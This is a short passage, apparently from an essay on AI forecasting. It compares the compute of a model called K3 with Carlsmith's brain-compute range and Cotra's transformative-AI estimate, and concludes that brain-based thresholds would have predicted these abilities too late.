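That is below the bottom of Carlsmith's range and about 1/1,500 of the rate Cotra expected a transformative model to need. Fluent text, working code and broad factual knowledge therefore require far less computing than a whole brain was thought to use. A forecaster who took the synapse count as the threshold for those abilities would have expected them much too late. This does not prove Carlsmith's estimate too high, because K3 does not do everything a brain does.
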